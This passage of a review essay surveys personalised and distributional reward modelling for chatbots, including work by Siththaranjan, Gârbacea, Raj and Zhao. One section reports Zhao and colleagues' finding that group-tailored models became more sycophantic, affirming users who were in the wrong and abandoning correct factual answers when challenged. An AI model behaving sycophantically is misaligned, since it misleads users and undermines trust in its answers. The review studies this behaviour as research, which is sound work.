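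*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) proposes another check. It predicts a person's choices with a reward fitted to that person, one fitted to a random other person and one fitted to everybody, and measures the gain from personalisation as the difference in accuracy between the first two. This shows whether the model has learned anything specific to the person, but developers deciding whether to replace a pooled model need the comparison with the reward fitted to everybody. If the three accuracies were 66%, 58% and 65%, the personal reward would gain 8 points over the random other person's reward and 1 point over the pooled one.

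A small average gain can also hide a large effect on a few prompts, as Siththaranjan and colleagues' jailbreak tests showed. For PRISM, scarce data and noisy choices probably cause much of the difficulty, but we can't measure how much without repeated questions.

### Flagging disagreement when the user is unknown

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, needs no information about who made each choice. It gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number. In one version, the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response. The loss when an annotator prefers a to b is

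−log Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √( s(a)² + s(b)² ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s brings the predicted preference closer to 50–50. Another version drops the normal curve and learns a probability for each of several fixed scores.

To measure disagreement across a dataset, the researchers calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of s²).

A low r² means that the text of a response explains little of the variation in its value. For the first version, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture, so the method detected a conflict that the researchers already knew about.

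Developers can then train the chatbot cautiously by scoring each response near the bottom of its range. With the version that uses fixed scores, the reward model preferred the harmful answer on 13% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25% for the ordinary pooled model. The caution matters, because ranking by the mean score raised that share to 32%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66% with cautious scoring, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

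Caution can hurt a minority, though. In the college-admissions example, grant information has a mean value of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.40, compared with 0.08 and 0.04 for general advice. Even if the model learned these values exactly, a cautious score would favour general advice because people disagree less about it, and the students who need the grant would lose out again.

A wide range is probably more useful as a warning. The chatbot could ask what the user wants, or developers could collect more labels on that kind of prompt. Someone would still have to find out why people disagreed, since careless labeling and ambiguous questions also widen the range.

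### The case for personal preferences

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooling preferences serves an average user who may not exist. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and tone gets answers that fit poorly on all three. She thinks a model that adapts to each user could help such people without making answers worse for the majority, and would respect people's freedom to decide what they value.

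She answers several objections:

- **Most users are already satisfied.** They have never tried a personal model, she replies, and a high average can hide people whom the current one serves badly.
- **Personal models cost too much.** Developers can keep one large model and add a small set of personal weights. She cites a system that serves thousands of these add-ons from a single graphics processor.
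- **Preferences change with mood and context.** Some are fairly stable, such as a person's level of expertise, and she wants models to treat these differently from passing needs.
- **Personal models would trap people in filter bubbles.** She accepts the danger and proposes that models keep showing users other views. She also cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question, so shared models can narrow debate too.

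As evidence that personalisation helps, Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks such as writing a headline in an author's style. These gains show that a person's history can help a model, but LaMP doesn't test whether people prefer a personal chatbot to one trained on pooled data. Her claim that no one has to be worse off is also optimistic, because Raj's correction made predictions worse for more than a quarter of people, though a developer could switch it off for anyone it didn't help.

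Better predictions may not produce better answers either. Raj cites work by Rezk and colleagues that found only weak correlations (0.08 to 0.31) between the ranking of reward models by accuracy and the ranking of the resulting chatbots. *Personalized RewardBench* found a strong relationship, so the result may depend on the benchmark.

### Side effects of training for a group

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether tailoring models to a group made them more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They tailored four base models to each of 13 groups by describing the user's group in the prompt, by supervised fine-tuning and by DPO, which produced 156 versions. The test questions did not mention any group.

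One test used 200 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An AI judge scored how strongly each model's reply affirmed the poster, from 1 to 5. DPO models trained for Democrats scored 0.26 to 0.34 points higher than those trained for Republicans, depending on the base model. In another test, the user challenged the model's answers to 1,000 factual questions. On average, the Democratic models changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 10% of questions and the Republican models on 13%.

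When a user doubted a correct answer or suggested a wrong one, average accuracy fell more for models trained with supervised fine-tuning (7.6 points) than for models trained with DPO (5.1 points).

These results don't show that group training makes models more sycophantic overall. The shifts went in both directions, and a model could become more affirming while accepting less of the user's account. Zhao and colleagues note that some shifts may reflect moral views learned from the survey answers, since a model that has learned one side's view of family duties will judge a family quarrel differently. They trained each version only once and trained none on randomly chosen groups of respondents, so they can't separate the effect of the demographic group from other differences between the training sets.

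The factual test still raises a problem for Gârbacea's proposal to personalise style and keep accuracy the same for everyone. The training data here contained only opinion questions, yet the models differed in how well they defended correct facts. Developers who personalise one kind of behaviour therefore have to check whether others have changed too.

The gains were also unequal, even though the compared groups received the same amount of training data. The match with Democrats' most common answers rose by 13 points and the match with Republicans' by 7, which roughly doubled the gap between the two parties. The match rose by 9 points for women and 3 for men. Zhao and colleagues caution that the unequal gains aren't necessarily unfair, because some groups' answers may differ more from the starting model's or be less consistent.

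### Stereotypes, privacy and other people

Personalising by group risks stereotyping. Telling the model only the user's group raised the match with that group's answers by about 1 point on average, but changed the sycophancy scores about as much as DPO did. Training on a group's answers raised the match more, but each model learned only the group's most common answer, so a Republican who disagrees with most Republicans may get a worse match than before.

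A personal reward model can avoid crude stereotypes by learning from a person's own choices instead of demographic labels, but when it has little data about someone, it still has to rely on data from other people. Raj notes that shrinkage pulls the estimates for people with few ratings most strongly towards the average. If members of a minority supply fewer ratings, their models will be the least personalised, and he recommends checking separately how the method affects them.

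Collecting more data about each person would help but would reduce their privacy. Gârbacea warns that seemingly harmless preferences can reveal a person's politics, health or sexual orientation, and that a company or political campaign could use a detailed profile to manipulate that person. She wants developers to collect as little as possible and to let users inspect, correct and delete what a model has learned about them. These safeguards limit misuse, but people with the most unusual tastes still have to reveal the most before a model can serve them well.

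A personal reward model may also learn preferences that it shouldn't satisfy, such as a wish for false medical claims or help harassing someone. Gârbacea proposes letting users choose tone, length and technical level, with safeguards on value-laden topics and the same rules for everyone on facts, safety and harm to others. But people disagree about what counts as harmful, as the DICES ratings show. She proposes public deliberation and a right to contest the rules, so society again has to combine people's views to set the limits.

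Some decisions can't be left to personal reward models. If a hospital uses a model to help decide who receives a kidney, matching the model to each doctor's values would make a patient's chances depend on which doctor was on duty. A chatbot that moderates a forum has to apply the same rules to everyone. A record of who wants what can improve these shared decisions, but someone still has to choose how to combine the preferences, whether by average reward, Nash learning or a max-min objective.
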